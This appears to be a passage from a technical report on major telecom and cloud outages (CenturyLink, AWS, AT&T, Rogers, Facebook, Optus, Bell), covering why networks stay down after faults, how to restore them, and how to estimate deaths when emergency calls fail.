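The FCC put the outage at almost 37 hours and counted at least 886 undelivered 911 calls. The Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission's *State regulators fine CenturyLink more than $1.3 million for 911 outage* reports nearly 50 hours and at least 13,000 failed calls in Washington State alone. The durations may differ because the regulators used different end times, since the start and stop times in Horne's notice are also about 50 hours apart. The call counts are harder to reconcile. CenturyLink maintained that 911 calls went through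 where it was the emergency provider, though some arrived without the caller's location. The FCC's count is better treated as a minimum than as a national total.

After the outage, CenturyLink began monitoring the measurements that can reveal this type of fault and said it would find and stop invalid packets faster (Channel Futures, *FCC Investigating Widespread CenturyLink Outage*). It also paid $500,000 to settle the federal investigation (Gately, 2020, *'Completely Unacceptable' CenturyLink Network Outage Prompts $500,000 FCC Fine*).

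Monitoring helps only if staff or software can recognise a message flood. In April 1998, a faulty upgrade procedure on one circuit card led to a flood of false management messages in an AT&T data network. The monitoring system classified them as normal recovery traffic. Customers lost service for six to 26 hours, according to IEEE's *Frame relay outage causes disruption in AT&T network*. Message flooding has also disrupted the US air traffic network.

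### Conflicting controllers: Amazon Web Services, October 2025

AWS rents computing services to other organisations. One of these services is DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services also use. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name to get the address of working equipment. These addresses change constantly, so AWS automated the updates.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two types of program. A Planner monitors the equipment and regularly produces a new plan listing the addresses to use and how much traffic each should get. An Enactor writes the latest plan into the name records. AWS ran three Enactors independently in separate locations so that updates would continue if one failed.

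Late on 19 October 2025, two Enactors interfered with each other in AWS's Northern Virginia region. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events is AWS's:

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Fast Enactor | DynamoDB's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in use, then starts work | Not yet involved | Plan 99 |
| 2 | Gets stuck retrying other records | Takes the much newer plan 110 and applies it everywhere | Plan 110 |
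| 3 | Reaches DynamoDB's record and writes plan 100, relying on its old check | Starts deleting plans much older than 110 | Plan 100 |
| 4 | Has finished with this record | Deletes plan 100 | Empty |

The record became empty at 11:48pm Pacific time. DynamoDB's equipment was still there, but new connections could not find it. The Enactors could not repair the record because the plan it referred to no longer existed, which blocked every later update. Engineers identified the problem at 12:38am and restored the name records by 2:25am. Other services took much longer, partly because of overload during recovery. The whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

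The failure required unlucky timing. If the delayed Enactor had written its plan slightly earlier, the fast one would have replaced it with plan 110. AWS calls the interaction unlikely, but rare errors still occur when a system makes enough updates. If one update in a billion went wrong this way, a system making ten million updates a day would fail once every hundred days on average.

The design allowed a gap between checking a plan and using it. A safer program would compare versions in the same operation that writes the record, and would not replace plan 110 with plan 100. The deletion program should also have been unable to remove a plan in use. A third safeguard, a rule that automation must never leave an important service with no addresses, would have worked even if no one had foreseen the race.

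Before the failure, an engineer could have seen that one Enactor kept retrying and was falling further behind the newest plan. An alarm on that gap might have given some warning, although AWS does not say how long the delay lasted. After the failure, the clearest sign was that lookups for one name failed while the equipment behind it was healthy.

A second conflict followed that morning, when AWS brought new servers into use before their network settings had arrived. An automated health checker found the servers faulty and removed them, then restored them when a later check succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the checker, which began removing healthy capacity too. At 9:36am engineers stopped the automatic removals, which brought the capacity back. The disruption affected services including Amazon Connect, which runs call centres, and some callers heard busy tones or silence.

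AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide. It said that before turning them back on, it would fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer, which shares traffic among servers, could remove after failed health checks.

Mobile networks already have rules for conflicts between different functions, such as load balancing and energy saving, but AWS's first conflict was between two copies of the same program, each doing its assigned job. An operator that adds a second controller as a backup therefore needs to test the two together, including when one runs late.

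### Recognising the mechanism early

All three mechanisms can make many machines fail within minutes, so engineers cannot tell them apart from a list of failed equipment. It helps to have restart times, the volume of management traffic and a record of which program last changed each setting, all timed by the same clock and stored where engineers can read them during an outage.

| Mechanism | Early sign | Barrier |
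|---|---|---|
| Recovery messages | Machines restart repeatedly, each soon after a neighbour returns | Limit the messages that follow a restart, and keep some machines on different software |
| Flooding | Management traffic and processor load rise, but customer traffic does not | Make packets expire, filter them at every node and turn off unused channels |
| Conflicting controllers | One controller falls behind, or a setting keeps changing back | Check versions at the moment of writing, forbid empty records and cap automatic removals |

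## Finding why a failed network stays down and how to restore it

When CenturyLink's engineers removed the faulty module in December 2018, the packets it had produced kept circulating. In other long outages, the network has also stayed down for a different reason after engineers removed the first fault. Sometimes the phones or servers trying to reconnect overload the equipment that has to let them back in. Sometimes engineers can't find or remove the fault because their tools run over the failed network.

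### An overload that outlasts its cause

In a metastable failure, an overload keeps itself going after its trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term for large computer systems and distinguished three states. A stable system recovers from a temporary overload by itself. A vulnerable system handles its normal load, but a big enough disturbance can push it into the metastable state, where it is fully busy but does almost no useful work.

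Brooker (2021), in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, explains how a queue can keep a system down after the original fault has ended. A short fault makes requests pile up until the wait is longer than the senders allow, so they give up and send again. The system then works through old requests that nobody is waiting for, while new copies join the queue. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a simulated server whose queue had not emptied ten minutes after the extra load ended.

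Operators accept vulnerable systems because they are cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, points out that retries carry a similar hidden risk. They lower the everyday error rate, so a team that watches only that rate will keep adding them, even though they can turn a small outage into a long one.

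Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. In a metastable failure, an overload sustains itself. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers directly cut the load in over 55% of them. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours. The organisations were cloud and internet companies, not phone networks, and many reports gave so little detail that the researchers had to judge whether an overload had sustained itself. The survey is good evidence that metastable failures recur and that reducing load is a common way to end them, but it can't show what share of all outages are metastable.

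Bronson and colleagues treat the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause, since many triggers can start the same loop. Brooker agrees, though he thinks they overstate how new the idea is. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) extends the idea to failures that do not show up as overload. It traces them to feedback between components that each work correctly, so testing components one at a time would not find the loop.

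During the AWS outage of October 2025, the system that manages AWS's physical servers, which has to keep renewing a lease on each one, could not do so while the DynamoDB database was unreachable. Panto's *Inside AWS Latest Outage* reports that once the database was back, the system tried to renew thousands of expired leases at once and made no progress. Engineers had to hold back incoming work and restart many of the system's machines, which cleared the queues at around 5:28am, three hours after they had repaired the original fault.

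### Ten million phones trying to reconnect

Suppose a one-minute fault disconnects ten million phones from a core that can register 10,000 a second. If the phones' attempts to reconnect were spaced to match that rate, all of them would have service again in about 17 minutes. But if they all retry every 10 seconds, the core receives a million attempts a second, 100 times its capacity.

What happens next depends on how much work it takes to turn a phone away. Let C be the number of registrations the core can complete in a second, N the number of phones waiting, r the seconds between one phone's attempts, and c the work of refusing an attempt as a fraction of the work of a full registration. While attempts exceed capacity, the number of phones that get back on each second is

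(C − cN/r) / (1 − c),

or zero if refusals use up all the capacity. Small differences in c matter a great deal:

| Work of one refusal, compared with a registration | Time until all ten million phones are back |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 minutes |
| 0.5% | 23 minutes |
| 0.9% | 42 minutes |
| 1% or more | Never, unless something changes |

In the last row, the core spends all its time refusing phones, even though the original fault lasted only a minute and nothing is still broken. The network gets stuck once N reaches Cr/c. With c at 1%, a fault that disconnected five million phones would clear by itself in about 11 minutes, but one that disconnected ten million would not. An operator could recover from several medium-sized outages without discovering that a larger one would not clear without intervention. If a core starts to register a phone and then fails partway through, its c is far above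 1%.

Random delays solve part of the problem. If ten million phones lost service at the same moment and had identical timers, they would all try to reconnect at once, every 10 seconds. Adding some randomness to the timers would smooth these bursts, but the phones would still average a million attempts a second, so the waits also have to be much longer. If each phone made its first attempt at a random moment in the next 20 minutes, about 8,300 attempts would arrive each second and the core would keep up. But the average phone would wait ten minutes, even if its owner needed an ambulance, so emergency calls need an exemption.

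A phone also can't detect how many others are waiting, so some systems double the wait after each failure. If the wait started at 10 seconds and no phone got through, attempts would fall below capacity after seven doublings, or about 21 minutes. By then, some phones would sit idle for many minutes after the core had room for them.

An admission limit lets the network control how many phones try to reconnect at once. The operator might reopen the network to 90,000 phones at a time. Even if all of them tried every 10 seconds, the core would receive 9,000 attempts a second and have some capacity to spare. The limit works best at the base stations, which can signal phones not to try. If the core has to reject the attempts itself, each rejection uses some of its capacity.

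These figures are invented, and any of several stages in a real core can become the bottleneck. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues propose combining queueing equations like the one above with simulations and emulated services to predict the conditions in which a service becomes vulnerable. An operator could do this before an outage, using its own phones' retry timers and its core's measured capacity.

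### AT&T Mobility, 22 February 2024

The largest recent example of a reconnection backlog on a phone network comes from AT&T's mobile business. The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) gives this sequence, in US Central time:

- 2:42am: During routine night maintenance, an employee added a new piece of equipment to the live network. Its settings were wrong, and nobody had carried out the peer review that AT&T's procedures required.
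- 2:45am: Other equipment passed the error on because it lacked a control that would have stopped it. An automatic protection then cut the voice and 5G data systems off from the towers to keep the error from spreading. This disconnected every device on the network, more than 125 million in all.
- About 4:45am: AT&T finished removing the faulty equipment, which is a form of rollback.
- 5:00am: The infrastructure for FirstNet, the service AT&T runs for emergency workers, was working again. AT&T had put it ahead of ordinary customers.
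- 12:30pm: Device registrations returned to normal. Some calls, including calls to 911, kept failing into the afternoon.

AT&T took about two hours to remove the fault, but the outage lasted at least twelve. All the devices then tried to register at once, which far exceeded what AT&T's systems could handle. Engineers turned off access to congested systems and rebooted equipment to reduce the backlog. The FCC does not call this a metastable failure, and most customers were back by early morning, so the congestion may simply have been a very long queue. The public account does not show whether it would have cleared without those steps.

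The outage blocked more than 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 calls to 911. People often redial, so the number of people calling for help was probably smaller. AT&T's towers remained on, and its customers could reach 911 only if their phones connected to another operator instead.

The FCC criticised AT&T for setting up the network to enter this protection without preparing to leave it. The FCC did not estimate what the error would have done if the network had stayed connected, so nobody outside AT&T can tell whether the protection did more harm than good. Brooker's general objection to systems that change their behaviour under overload, that such modes are hard to reason about, applies here. Staff rarely see one in use and have even less chance to practise leaving it at full scale. An operator that wants this kind of protection should find out whether it can disconnect one region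 at a time, and should have an admission limit ready for when the protection ends.

The FCC also thought that more registration capacity would have shortened the outage. In the invented example, doubling the capacity would raise the point at which the network gets stuck from 10 million to 20 million phones. But much of that equipment would normally sit idle, and phones that retried every 5 seconds would cancel the gain. Admission limits are likely to be cheaper, and the Canadian operator Rogers has shown they can work on a national network. Rogers learned to let phones back on gradually after an outage in April 2021, and did so again when its network failed the following year.

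### Repair tools that fail with the network

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, traces the long Rogers outage of 8 July 2022 to a filter that staff deleted at 4:43am while upgrading the core network. The filter had limited the routing information reaching the core routers. Without it, they received more routes than their memory could hold, and they had no overload limit to protect them. Within 15 minutes, more than 12 million customers had lost mobile, internet and home phone service.

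This was the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the project high risk, but its risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating to "low" for this phase because the earlier phases had gone well. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get senior approval.

Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. The management network, which engineers use to reach equipment remotely, ran over the core that had failed. The operations centre had no connection from another company. Most staff used Rogers phones, and Rogers did not send other operators' SIM cards to its remote sites until almost five hours into the outage. Without error logs from the failed routers, engineers first focused on the core routers that had crashed rather than the routers flooding them. Rogers had also made several changes that night, and staff began by reversing the wrong one.

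Once Rogers knew the cause, it restored the network region by region and limited registrations so that returning phones would not overload it. Xona Partners judged that this made the recovery smoother. Services were largely back by 7am the next day, about 26 hours after the change. The consultants also found that Rogers' earlier emergency drills had not exposed the missing backup links and SIM cards.

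Facebook had run into similar trouble nine months earlier, on 4 October 2021. Facebook (2021) explained that an engineer's command, meant to check the available capacity of the network between its data centres, took down that whole network. A program that should have blocked the command had a bug. Facebook's name lookup servers were still running, but each was programmed to withdraw its address from the internet if it could not reach a data centre. That rule is sensible when one site has a bad connection, but this time every site withdrew at once, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook.

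The loss of name lookup also broke many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate. Both the normal route into the data centres and the backup route were down, and Facebook did not explain why the backup had failed. Engineers had to go to the data centres in person, where security measures made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify even with physical access.

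Tools can also become unusable while still partly connected. During a Google Cloud outage in June 2019, engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their debugging tools had to compete for bandwidth on the congested network that the engineers were trying to repair.

### Out-of-band access and its weak points

Out-of-band access gives engineers a separate path to equipment when the main network is down. Typically, a small device at each site plugs into the routers' maintenance ports and connects to the operations centre over another company's mobile, fixed or satellite link. Engineers can then read logs and change settings as if they were on site. After its outage, Rogers built a separate management network, added links from other companies and gave all its incident response staff SIM cards from other operators. According to the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball*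 (2024), Rogers confirmed that it had implemented all the measures, including Xona's further recommendations.

The published version of Xona's report does not give the cost of this work. Rogers budgeted C$261 million for network separation, but that was mainly to give its mobile network its own core, a much larger project. As a rough illustration, a $100-a-month link at each of 2,000 sites would cost $2.4 million a year, before equipment and staff.

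Extra paths also weaken security, because each one gives attackers another way in. Facebook said that better day-to-day protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. This is easier to justify for a social network than for an operator that carries emergency calls, where someone could die because an outage lasted an extra hour. But an attacker who got in through a poorly guarded backup path could cause the same outage deliberately, so an operator should not weaken the login to speed up access. It can instead keep authorised staff close to the most important sites and rehearse the entry procedure with them.

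Several things can make out-of-band access fail along with the main network:

- The other company's link runs through the same cable or building, or even over capacity that it rents from the operator itself.
- Logging in requires the operator's name lookup, its central password server or the correct time. A wrong date like Telstra's could make the security certificates on both paths invalid.
- The backup link is a mobile one, and its network is crowded with the failed operator's customers.
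- Nobody has used the path for a year, and the password or SIM card has expired.

A dependency map should therefore have a row for the repair tools and include the same questions about their backup as it does for any safety service. The most convincing test is to disconnect a site from the main network and ask an engineer to log in and change a setting.

### Restoring service in order

The steps below are in an order based on these outages. A large operator would work on several steps at once, but it should have the limit in step 5 ready before completing step 6.

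1. Reach people and equipment. Move the response team to other operators' phones, open the out-of-band path, and send engineers to the main sites immediately. If remote access works after all, they can turn back.
2. Warn the services that depend on the network. Give this job to someone who is not repairing anything. Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that deliver 911 calls, and AT&T first notified its FirstNet customers 53 minutes after their infrastructure was back.
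3. Stop all planned changes, and decide which automation to pause.
4. List every recent change, including those that seem unrelated. Compare them with logs from the equipment that failed and from the equipment that feeds it.
5. Set an admission limit while the phones are still disconnected. Removing the fault first would release all of them at once, as happened at AT&T.
6. Remove the fault. Then check the supporting services that everything else uses, such as time, routing and name lookup, before restarting the core and the voice system.
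7. Restore emergency calls and emergency workers first, then other customers one area at a time. Rogers put mobile service ahead of fixed lines so that the largest number of people could reach 911, which Xona considered justified.
8. Raise the limit in steps. Watch how many phones register successfully, and lower the limit again if successes fall while attempts rise. Watch the power supply too: Facebook's data centres had each dropped their use by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems.
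9. Make test emergency calls from different areas and types of phone. Keep the incident open until failed calls, as well as registrations, are back to normal.
10. Turn the automation back on one controller at a time, initially letting it recommend changes without making them.

In step 3, staff should pause a controller if its measurements may be wrong, if it keeps reversing their repairs, or if it is removing equipment faster than they can check it. AWS's engineers did this when they stopped the automatic health checks that were removing working capacity. Staff should leave on any software that limits load or only measures the network.

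Switching off a controller can cause an outage. In 2019, Google's network ran normally for several minutes after its control software stopped, then lost routes between some locations. Staff need to know beforehand what the equipment will do without each controller and for how long. They also need a way to switch off each controller without going through the controller itself.

Even in a heavily automated network, enough people on every shift must be able to do the following by hand:

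- log in to a router by its numerical address, without name lookup or the company's central login
- read its logs and load the last working settings
- pause each controller and confirm that it has stopped
- set and lift the admission limit
- restart the core's systems in the right order
- send emergency calls by another route

They will keep these skills only if they practise. Facebook credits its orderly return to "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, though it had never simulated the loss of the entire network between its data centres. Xona recommended that Rogers go beyond drills in which staff talk through a scenario. A telecoms operator can't safely disconnect a region where people may need to call an ambulance, so it would have to run most of these drills on a realistic copy of the network. It can still take away the team's normal phones,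 name lookup and automated tools during the exercise, and time how long they take to find a planted fault.

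## Estimating the harm when emergency calls fail

Operators usually report how many customers an outage affected and how many hours it lasted. But the harm to people who need an ambulance depends on how many emergency calls failed, how many of those calls were for conditions where minutes matter, and how long the callers took to get help another way.

### From the handset to the dispatcher

An emergency call passes through six stages and can fail at any of them.

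1. The phone recognises the emergency number and picks a network. Its software can get this wrong. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* mentions Google Pixel 6A phones that could not reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call.
2. A nearby cell accepts the call.
3. The operator's core and voice system set up the call and send it out through a gateway.
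4. The operator hands the call to whoever runs the emergency number. For an Optus customer in Australia, this happens where Optus's network joins Telstra's. In Canada, Bell, Telus and SaskTel run the 911 network.
5. A person or a program directs the call to the right place. In Australia, call centre staff answer first and transfer the caller to police, fire or ambulance. A 90-minute fault at Telstra's call centre hampered these transfers, and the regulator ACMA fined the company just over A$3 million, according to Australia's Department of Infrastructure.
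6. A local dispatcher sends help, and can often coach the caller until it arrives.

Camp-on, the switch to another operator's network, gets around failures in stage 2 and sometimes in stage 3. It does not help with failures in stages 4 to 6 if every operator's calls go through the same equipment there. On 22 July 2026, for example, Bell could not route 911 calls to the centre in Brandon that covers most of Manitoba outside Winnipeg. Calls from 84 people failed over nearly four hours, according to Pindera (2026), *No critical incidents, adverse public safety events resulted from July 911 outage*.

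### Why a live tower can trap a phone

A phone chooses a network by the radio signals it receives. If its own operator's base stations are transmitting, the phone will try to call through them, according to the Department of Infrastructure. It cannot check beforehand whether the core network behind them is working. When the call fails, the phone may try another network, but this depends on its software, the network's timers and whether it receives an error message. If another operator covers the area, an emergency caller is therefore safer when their own operator's tower is switched off than when it transmits but cannot complete a call.

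The entire national network of Optus, Australia's second-largest operator, failed on 8 November 2023. The outage affected around 10 million customers (Davis, 2024, *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability*). Richard Bean, a former deputy chair of ACMA, reviewed it for the government. He found that Optus's 4G and 5G towers had shut down, which let phones look for another network, but its 3G towers had kept transmitting. Some phones tried to call through those towers, and the calls did not connect. Optus first thought 228 emergency calls had failed, but the number was around 2,700.

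Canada's regulator described a similar contrast between two Rogers outages in testimony on openparliament.ca. When the radio network failed, 911 calls went through on any other carrier within reach, but when Rogers later lost all connectivity, it could not pass on 911 calls.

Bean recommended that operators shut down their towers during such an outage, a step the industry calls wilting. Since 1 November 2025, Australian rules have required a mobile operator to wilt its network when the core fails. This solves the 2023 problem, but if software decides when to wilt, it could misread a measurement and switch off a healthy network. Nearby operators might not have capacity for all the extra phones. The rule also applies only to core outages. Six weeks before it took effect, Optus had an outage in which almost everything except emergency calls kept working.

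### Optus, 18 September 2025

Optus's contractor, Nokia, was upgrading 18 firewalls, devices that filter network traffic. The first 15 upgrades went well. The sixteenth, at the Regency Park exchange in South Australia, blocked most emergency calls in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales for about 14 hours.

TelSoc gives a detailed account of Kerry Schott's investigation for the Optus board. Firewalls of this type don't normally need isolating, and nobody had isolated them in six earlier upgrades of the same type. But an Optus engineer had doubts and decided to isolate the equipment "to err on the side of caution". That is safe only if someone diverts the traffic first. Optus instructed Nokia to lock the gateway, which stops it from taking calls, but did not clearly instruct it to divert calls beforehand.

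Nokia then chose a 2022 procedure that did not automatically include the diversion, although it had used a newer procedure at the same exchange weeks earlier. Three peer reviews missed the omission. If each review had an independent 50% chance of catching an error, one error in eight would get past all three. The real chance of a miss was probably higher, because all three reviewers were reading the same document and nothing in it looked wrong. Nokia also rated the change both urgent and "no impact", which allowed the change to skip a deeper engineering review.

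Nokia locked the gateway shortly after midnight. Ordinary calls failed briefly until phones registered again through other gateways. Each emergency call, however, needed a new registration attempt, and the phone had to determine whether to try another gateway, operator or radio technology. Of 605 attempts, 84 found another path within Optus and 66 connected through another operator. The other 455, about 75%, never connected.

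The warning signs began within minutes:

| Time | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes after work began | An alert at Nokia | Staff took it for a side effect of the planned work |
| About half an hour later | A second alert | Optus asked whether the upgrade was the cause, but nobody investigated |
| After the night's work | Checks showed call failures rising | Engineers missed it |
| From 10:13am | Five customers reported that they could not reach Triple Zero | Call centre staff followed a script and did not pass the reports on |
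| 1:31pm | South Australia's ambulance service contacted Optus | Optus tested emergency calls and declared a major incident at 1:51pm |
| 2:20pm | Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway | Calls connected again within minutes |

Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total. Suppose it normally carried 400 an hour across the country, 43 of them through this gateway. Losing three-quarters of the 43 would lower the national total by 8%, which is hard to distinguish from a quiet hour, but the fall would be unmistakable at the gateway. The emergency call centre could not detect the problem either, because the missing calls never reached it. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra's monitoring showed nothing unusual.

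The fault was probably harder to notice because ordinary calls recovered automatically, so most customers had no reason to complain. A closed-loop system that judged the change by overall call success could have made the same mistake as the engineers. To avoid this, it would need to measure emergency calls separately for each gateway and undo the change if those calls stopped connecting.

### The ten-second timer

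Schott could not fully explain why so few calls camped on to other networks. The clearest difference between Optus and other Australian operators was the setting of a timer that controls how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect. Other operators set it between 150 and 600 seconds. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 because of the trouble with Pixel phones, so that those phones could retry sooner. Optus has since returned it to 600 seconds.

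The short timer appears to have made camp-on less likely, but the evidence is indirect. In laboratory tests, Apple phones that received a rejection within ten seconds usually retried by a second route, often successfully. Those that received no response searched for a 3G network, although Australia's operators had closed theirs. Some then reached another operator after 40 to 60 seconds, and others never did. Samsung phones tried several routes at once, but their successful calls often took as long. A caller who hears a minute of silence may well hang up first, as Schott pointed out, so some of the failed calls might have connected if the caller had waited.

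The Telstra outage of July 2026 offers a rough comparison. Other operators carried about 3,200 more emergency calls from Telstra customers than usual, while about 600 calls failed. Camp-on therefore seems to have worked for most callers, compared with about one in nine at Optus. The Telstra figure includes repeat calls and probably tests, so the true gap may be smaller. But a gap in this direction makes sense, because Telstra's fault disconnected many phones from the network entirely, while Optus's left them connected to towers that worked for everything else. An August 2024 outage at a third operator, TPG, also fits this pattern, since the Department of Infrastructure says that most emergency calls camped on successfully.

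Wilting its towers might not have helped Optus. The department noted at the time that the fault might not count as a core outage under the new rules, and that shutting down the towers would have cut off every customer in the affected states. Optus also did not know that emergency calls were failing, so it had no reason to wilt the towers.

Schott recommended encouraging customers to check that their phones can reach Triple Zero, but also noted that Australian rules require operators to minimise calls that are not genuine. An operator can avoid this conflict by counting the real emergency calls that enter and leave each gateway.

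### Why early reports gave other death counts

According to the Department of Infrastructure's *DITRDCSA Opening Statement*, Optus told the government at 2:52pm on the day of the outage that it had fixed the problem, which might have affected up to ten calls. The figure then rose to 624 and later 631, before Schott put it at 605 attempts.

The number of deaths changed for a different reason. Welfare checks and police inquiries found people who had died after someone tried to call for them, but finding a death does not show that the failed call caused it. A government situation report from 24 September lists four possible cases:

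- an eight-week-old boy in South Australia
- a 68-year-old woman in South Australia
- a 74-year-old man in Western Australia
- another person in Western Australia who "may also have died" as a result

By then, South Australian police considered the boy's death unlikely to be due to the outage. The department's later statement gave three deaths. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* describes four as the initial count, and Optus later reduced it to two after hearing from police. Some later reports still gave four, including iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court*, which covers the case that ACMA brought in July 2026.

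The best current estimate is two deaths, but it is provisional. Coroners were still investigating in September 2026, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. They have to judge whether each person would have lived if the call had connected, and sometimes no one can know. The count could also be too low, because if a family gave up on the phone and drove to hospital, the hospital's records might not show that a call had failed.

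### Was it carelessness?

Schott listed at least ten mistakes and blamed them on a careless attitude to an essential service and poor discipline in following procedure. Optus's chairman promised financial penalties and, in some cases, dismissal.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, strongly disagreed in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*. He argued that it makes little sense to count the upgrade itself as a mistake, because the engineers on the night followed a procedure that colleagues had chosen and reviewed. He also thought Schott had skipped the most useful questions, which were why Nokia chose the 2022 procedure and what made the alerts look like harmless side effects of planned work. The review calls the first "unclear", and Hochstein saw little sign that anyone had tried to find out. He also pointed out that two of the decisions behind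 the failure, the isolation and the shorter timer, were attempts to make things safer.

Hochstein goes too far when he says that none of the ten mistakes involved departing from a process. Some engineers missed planning meetings, and the unjustified "no impact" rating let the change bypass a review meant to catch such errors. He also acknowledges that he doesn't know what limits Schott worked under. But his main point stands, because an operator can't learn what to change from a verdict of carelessness. Schott's own findings are more useful for that. Staff had raised doubts about the instructions, but nobody escalated them, and she noted that poor morale in the offshore teams might discourage people from challenging errors. Threatening to dismiss staff could make them even less willing to speak up.

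The disagreement matters for automation because replacing the engineers with software would prevent careless mistakes but not errors in the procedure. A program following the 2022 procedure would also have locked the gateway, and faster. A control that prevents any gateway from being locked until emergency calls have moved elsewhere would have worked with software or with staff, whether careful or careless.

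### Bell, 17 September 2026: a failure without a change

Controls on changes do not prevent failures that occur when no change is being made. One such failure began at 2:13am Central time on 17 September 2026, when Bell's next-generation 911 platform, which carries emergency calls as internet data, stopped accepting new calls and transferring them to local centres. The outage lasted 87 minutes, until 3:40am. MobileSyrup's *Bell reveals cause behind 87-minute 911 outage across six provinces* (2026) and most other reports put the number of affected provinces at six, though one gives five.

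Kitching (2026), in *Software glitch caused multi-provincial 911 outage*, quotes Bell's explanation that "a latent software issue" had "triggered an unexpected condition" in some components. Bell told the regulator that neither a cyberattack nor any change to the network was the cause. So the fault was already in the software before the outage, much as AT&T's had been in 1990. The published version of Bell's report does not describe the circumstances that triggered it.

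Automation also limited the damage. Bell's SafetyNet, a separate system that reroutes 911 calls, was among the backups that carried calls that night (Blake, 2026, *Bell Restores Next-Gen 911 After Early-Morning Glitch in Six Provinces*). A Bell spokeswoman said that software immediately picked up the "vast majority" of calls from Bell customers and sent them to 911 centres (Kitching, 2026, *Bell network problem behind 90-minute overnight 911 outage in Manitoba*). Her statement did not cover customers of other operators whose 911 calls also depend on Bell's platform. The published report does not give the number of callers affected, so nobody outside Bell and the regulator can check how well the backup worked.

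### Putting a number on the harm

A simple estimate of the deaths from an outage multiplies three quantities:

expected deaths = N × s × d

N is the number of emergency calls that failed, s is the share of them that concerned a time-critical emergency, and d is the risk of death that the delay added for those patients.

**Failed calls (N).** An estimate made on the first day needs a wide range. Both of Optus's first counts were far too low, although N should be the easiest of the three to estimate. Some operators also count calls while others count people, and one person may call many times.

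**Time-critical share (s).** Telstra's welfare checks suggest that at least about a fifth of failed calls are real emergencies. The share was presumably higher for Optus, whose callers had heard no news of an outage that might lead them to test their phones. If between a fifth and all of the failed calls were real emergencies, and 5% to 10% of those were time-critical, s is between 1% and 10%. The 5% and 10% are assumptions, which an assessor should replace with figures from the local ambulance service.

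**Added risk of death (d).** The best evidence is on cardiac arrest. Larsen, Eisenberg and colleagues, in *Predicting survival from out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (1993), studied patients in King County, Washington, whose hearts were in a rhythm that an electric shock can correct. They fitted this formula, with times in minutes from the collapse:

survival = 67% − 2.3% × (time to CPR) − 1.1% × (time to defibrillation) − 2.1% × (time to advanced care)

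Survival is about 37% when CPR starts after two minutes and the other two treatments after eight. If a failed call delays all three treatments by five minutes, survival falls to about 9%. If a bystander still starts CPR on time and only the ambulance is late, it is about 21%. A failed call may delay CPR as well as the ambulance, because the dispatcher would have coached the caller through CPR.

These patients had unusually good chances. Across all cardiac arrests outside hospital, only about one person in ten survives even when the call goes through, so a failed call can't raise the risk of death by more than about ten percentage points on average. The added risk could be higher for choking or severe bleeding, where prompt help saves most people. For many other emergencies, a few minutes seem to matter little. *Paramedic response time* (Pons et al., 2005) found that Denver patients whom paramedics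 reached within eight minutes were no more likely to survive than those reached later, though reaching higher-risk patients within four minutes did seem to help. The study covered ordinary ambulance delays, which are much shorter than the wait someone might face with no other working phone nearby. A range of 2% to 20% for d is a judgement based on this mixed evidence.

For the Optus outage of 2025, these inputs give:

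| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed calls (N) | 455 | 455 | 455 |
| Time-critical share (s) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Added risk of death (d) | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Expected deaths | 0.1 | 2.3 | 9.1 |

The high estimate is a hundred times the low one. The middle estimate is close to the two deaths that Optus reported, but this only weakly supports the method, because other reasonable inputs would have given one death or five.

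Past outages provide a rough check on the middle estimate. About 1,150 emergency calls failed during the Optus outage in 2025 and the Telstra and Bell outages in July 2026, counting each of Bell's 84 callers once. Two deaths have been linked to the Optus outage and none, so far, to the other two. That is one death per 575 failed calls, a rate about a third of the middle estimate. With only two deaths, chance alone means the underlying rate could be anywhere from one per 160 to one per 4,750.

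The comparison is biased in both directions. The Optus outage is well documented partly because people died, so including it makes the death rate look too high. Excluding it leaves no deaths in about 700 failed calls, which is still compatible with a true rate as high as one in 230. Operators and police can also miss deaths, which makes the rate look too low. Bell's statement that its July outage caused no critical incidents relied on what the Brandon call centre had heard roughly two weeks after the outage.

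Death statistics are unlikely to show whether an outage caused extra deaths. About five million people live in South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory, and roughly 55 of them die in any 14 hours. That number varies by seven or eight from chance alone, so two extra deaths would not be noticeable. Researchers would have to combine more than 50 outages of that size to have an even chance of detecting the effect. Tracing what happened to each person whose call failed, as coroners do for those who died, is slower but can provide an answer from a single outage.

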